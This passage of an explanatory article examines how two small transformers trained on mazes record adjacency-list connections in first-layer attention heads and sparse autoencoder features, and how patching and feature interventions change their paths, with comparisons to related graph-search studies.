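| Mazes solved | 96.6% | 94.3% |

The difference in size is exactly Stan's table of 512 position vectors, each 512 numbers long.

### From the separator back to two cells

In both models, some first-layer heads gather the two cells of a connection at the separator token that ends its entry in the adjacency list. These are the connectivity heads. Here is the first entry of the three-by-three example maze, with each token's position in the text:

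```
position     1      2      3      4
token      (1,2)  <-->   (0,2)    ;
```

From the semicolon, (0,2) is one token back and (1,2) is three tokens back. A connectivity head attends to one or both of these cells and skips the arrow. It does the same at the end of every later entry, at positions 8, 12 and so on. The order of the cells doesn't matter because the semicolon comes after both.

Heads 3, 5 and 7 of Stan's eight first-layer heads do this, as do all four of Terry's. Stan's heads divide the cells by parity (whether the coordinate sum is even or odd), and every connection has one cell of each kind. Head 3 favours the even cell, here (0,2), and head 7 favours the odd one, here (1,2). Head 5 more often splits its attention and sometimes attends to the odd cell in place of head 7. If the entry were reversed, head 3 would attend three tokens back instead of one, but still to (0,2), so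 Stan can record the same information for both orders.

The team traced this behaviour to matches between tokens and matches between positions. In head 3, the semicolon's query matches the keys of even cells best, while in heads 5 and 7 it matches those of odd cells best. The position vectors match in a band that recurs every four positions, which probably keeps the attention on the last few tokens. Terry's heads are harder to describe, because each seems to specialise in even or odd cells only in part of the grid.

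After position 100, Stan's heads attend five and seven tokens back instead, to the two cells of the previous entry. A fully connected five-by-five maze has 24 entries, so its last semicolon is at position 96. Stan's training data may have included few semicolons beyond that point, although some of the six-by-six mazes could have had longer lists. If the heads shift completely, every connection but the last is still recorded at a semicolon, one entry late. The shift alone would then not explain why Stan fails on mazes with longer lists than those in its training data.

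### Features for single connections

To examine the heads' outputs, Spies and colleagues multiplied each cell's embedding by each head's matrix M, which determines what the head adds to the vectors. This is most reliable in the first layer, before other heads have added anything to the cells' vectors. In Stan, head 3 produces its longest vectors for even cells and heads 5 and 7 mostly for odd ones, so each head's output is strongest for the cells it favours. The pattern is again much weaker in Terry.

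The team then searched for the connections without using the heads. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's residual stream just after the first layer. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as the sum of a few directions, called features, from a set of 2,048 in this case. On average, about 21 features are active at once in Terry and 28 in Stan. The team didn't have to specify in advance what the features should represent, whereas each of jirpy's linear probes had to target a particular wall.

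The team still had to work out which feature represents which connection. They first compared mazes with and without a given connection, but adding a connection can also change the solution, and with it the features related to the path. They switched to decision trees, which classify examples through a series of yes-or-no tests on feature values. Each tree used the features at a semicolon to predict whether the entry just before it was a particular connection. The team used 10,000 examples per connection, half with it and half without.

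In Terry, each connection has one feature that identifies it almost perfectly. Stan uses two features for each connection, one specific to it and a generic one, number 1422, that appears in the trees for all connections. A second autoencoder trained on Stan showed the same arrangement. Stan's feature for the connection between (4,4) and (4,5) is active whichever cell comes first, as expected if Stan's heads sort cells by parity.

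The autoencoders also seem to keep the information the models need, since replacing the original vectors with their reconstructions left each model's average error unchanged. This check is much more informative for Stan than for Terry, because replacing the vectors with zeros raised Stan's error from 6.35 to 8.61 but Terry's only from 8.18 to 8.52. Even serious damage to Terry's vectors might therefore not have shown up in its average error.

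### Matching the heads to the features

If the connectivity heads create these features, the two should point in the same direction. For each connection, Spies and colleagues calculated what Stan's three heads should jointly write:

v = sum over heads h and cells c of a(h,c) · M(h) · t(c)

where a(h,c) is the attention head h gives to cell c from the semicolon, M(h) is the head's matrix and t(c) is the cell's embedding. They compared v with the autoencoder's feature by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

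The agreement was excellent, but only after the team added the generic feature to each connection's own feature with a coefficient of −0.6, which they chose because it maximised the similarity. A sparse autoencoder normally adds features in positive amounts, so this combination doesn't describe what is in Stan's vectors at the semicolons. The fit is less suspicious because the team used the same coefficient for all 84 connections in a seven-by-seven grid. Subtracting the same vector everywhere can raise all the similarities, but it can't by itself pair each feature with its own connection.

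The team also tested the heads by patching, which requires no such coefficient. In 500 examples, they replaced one head's output at the semicolon for a given connection with that head's average output from mazes without the connection, and measured how much the connection's features changed. In Stan, each head mainly affected the features for the connections the attention analysis had assigned to it. This is causal evidence that the heads help create the features. The measured change also includes anything the first layer's MLP does to the heads' output, because the autoencoder reads the vector after the MLP.

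The size of the effect is less clear because the team scaled the results separately for each head, setting its largest effect on any feature to 100%. The scaled results show which connections a head contributes to, but not whether it contributes more than another head or whether patching it eliminates a feature or only weakens it. Terry's features also responded to patching, but without a clear pattern.

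### Adding and removing connections

Later layers might still not use these features. Spies and colleagues adopt a definition by the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, on which a world model must preserve the structure of its domain and be "causally efficacious", meaning that the transformer uses it to act. The first condition is easy to meet here because each separator records two cells named just before it, and the adjacency list already preserves the structure of the maze. So the claim that Stan and Terry have world models depends mostly on the second condition.

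The team tested this by switching features on and off and checking whether the model's path fitted the altered maze. They used 200 examples per connection and counted only those the model had originally solved. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. To add one, they raised its feature to the highest value seen in a small dataset. They did this at every semicolon, because a connection missing from the list has no semicolon of its own. A fixed value of 10 generally worked less well.

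In one example, the team switched on Terry's feature for the connection between (1,2) and (1,3), and Terry changed its path as if there were an opening there. Results like this are the best evidence in the paper, because random damage could easily make a model fail but would rarely produce the right path for a different maze.

The paper gives Terry's success rates only in a chart, but it states that adding connections tended to work better than removing them. In Stan, additions worked in 35% of cases and removals never did. The removals don't fairly test the features, though, because each one started with a maze that contained the additional connection, which made the list longer than any Stan had handled in training. Stan failed on these mazes before the feature could make any difference.

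The additions show that Stan's difficulty comes at least partly from long lists rather than from the number of connections. Stan could sometimes use an extra connection that the team inserted directly into its vectors, even when adding the same connection to the prompt would have made it fail.

Spies and colleagues suggest that a transformer may rely more on the presence of connections than on their absence. But the evidence for this asymmetry comes only from Terry, since removals in Stan failed for another reason, and the two interventions weren't equally strong. Adding a connection set the feature to its maximum at every separator, whereas removing one effectively changed only one separator, because the feature was almost always zero at the others. After a removal, the connection's two cells also remained in the list, where later layers could still read them.

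The team also uses Stan's two features to explain why earlier attempts to change a model's representation of a maze with linear probes failed. A probe gives one direction for "connected". If the model represents a connection with two features, that direction may mix them, so pushing the vector along it would also disturb the generic feature. This explanation is plausible for Stan but less so for jirpy, whose published probes read the marker that opens the path. That marker is not a semicolon, and nobody has shown that a similar generic feature exists there. Interventions along probe directions do not always fail either, since they worked well in the Sudoku transformer.

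### No experiment from head to path

Patching a head changes the features, and changing the features changes the path. The connectivity heads therefore probably help determine the path, but none of the experiments by Spies and colleagues tests this directly by patching a head and checking whether the path changes.

The evidence for the two steps doesn't quite match. Patching a head removes its contribution to a connection, which should weaken the connection's features, but the evidence that features affect the path comes mainly from strengthening them. Removing features was less effective in Terry and couldn't be tested in Stan. The clearest results also come from different models. Stan's heads are easier to interpret, but only 35% of additions worked in that model. Features are cleaner in Terry and removals worked there, but its heads are hard to interpret.

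A direct test would be to replace the connectivity heads' outputs at one semicolon with those for a different connection, let the model write its path, and see whether the path uses that connection.

In *One Model, Two Roles*, Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026) tested how blocking attention affects solutions in another type of maze model. The network applies the same four-layer transformer repeatedly to update two internal states. Only one of the two types of update receives the maze directly, and attention in those updates is more concentrated on nearby cells. When the researchers stopped cells from attending to the surrounding five-by-five window in those updates, the share of 30-by-30 mazes solved exactly fell from 71.0% to 0.0%. Blocking the same window in the other type of update reduced the share only to 68.5%.

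When Shen and colleagues allowed attention only within the window, the model solved just 1.6% of mazes. Almost any large restriction on these updates therefore ruins whole solutions, so the drop to zero is only weak evidence for local attention. Accuracy per cell is more informative. It was 93.8% with the nearby cells alone and 84.6% with an equally large random set, which supports a causal role for local attention. But the researchers changed all heads in all layers at once, and their window included cells behind walls, so the result can't establish what a connectivity head or an adjacency head does.

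### Recording early and looking up late

Adjacency heads and connectivity heads have similar names but different functions. The adjacency head is in hallway's last layer and works while the model follows a path. Connectivity heads are in the first layer and work while the model reads the list of connections, before there is a path. They record every connection, including the many that the path will not use. A later component must then retrieve the right ones, and an adjacency head could be that component. Spies and colleagues studied heads only in the first layer, so it is unknown whether Stan or Terry has an adjacency head.

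Cohen, Gromov and colleagues found late heads of roughly this kind in two-layer transformers that predict shortest paths (*Spectral Journey*, 2025). Their graphs have three to ten nodes and can contain loops. The input resembles the maze format, with a shuffled list of connected pairs (edges), each followed by a separator. In the second layer, one head attends from the current node to the separators of edges that contain it, and another attends to the separators of edges that contain the target.

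| | Adjacency head | Connectivity heads | Current-node head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in | hallway | Stan and Terry | Cohen and colleagues' models |
| Layer | last of six | first of six | last of two |
| Attends from | current cell of the path | separator of an entry | current node of the path |
| Attends to | connected cells | the entry's two cells | separators of edges that contain the node |

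In the model with four heads per layer, the current-node head's scaled attention averaged 0.75 on the relevant edges and 0.029 on the others. In the model with two heads per layer, the average on the relevant edges was only about three times that on the others. The head also gave less weight to the edge leading back to the previous node, which could help keep the path from doubling back.

The separators in these models seem to contain more than pairs of nodes. Distances between their vectors correlated strongly (0.92 in the four-head model) with distances from a standard mathematical method that places edges by how the whole graph connects them. Cohen and colleagues propose that the model chooses the edge at the current node that is closest to an edge at the target. This would also explain how it chooses at a fork, a choice that hallway's training mazes did not require. An algorithm based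 on this idea found the shortest path in 99.32% of test cases, compared with 99.42% for the transformer. The similar scores are weak evidence that the transformer uses the algorithm, since any two good solvers would score about the same. The researchers picked the heads by inspecting attention maps and did not report ablating them.

A theoretical result suggests that this division of labour is natural. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) constructs a two-layer transformer that carries out depth-first search, which follows one branch until it gets stuck and then backtracks. The first layer copies information from each token to the next, so the token for an edge's second node also holds information about the first. A second-layer head then finds the edges that start at the current node, raises the scores of their end points and lowers the scores of nodes already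 visited. Copying to the second node is enough because these edges, unlike maze connections, have a direction, and the starting node always comes first.

The computer-checked proofs also show that training can produce the lookup. But Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer in advance and trained only how the second layer's heads match tokens, so the proofs don't show that a model would learn to record the edges. They also prove that the size a one-layer model needs, measured as heads times width times numerical precision, grows in proportion to the number of edges. That probably rules out very little for a maze with a few dozen connections and a model as wide as Stan. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, which are more relevant at this scale, two-layer models learned to find shortest paths in graphs of up to ten nodes, and one-layer models did not.
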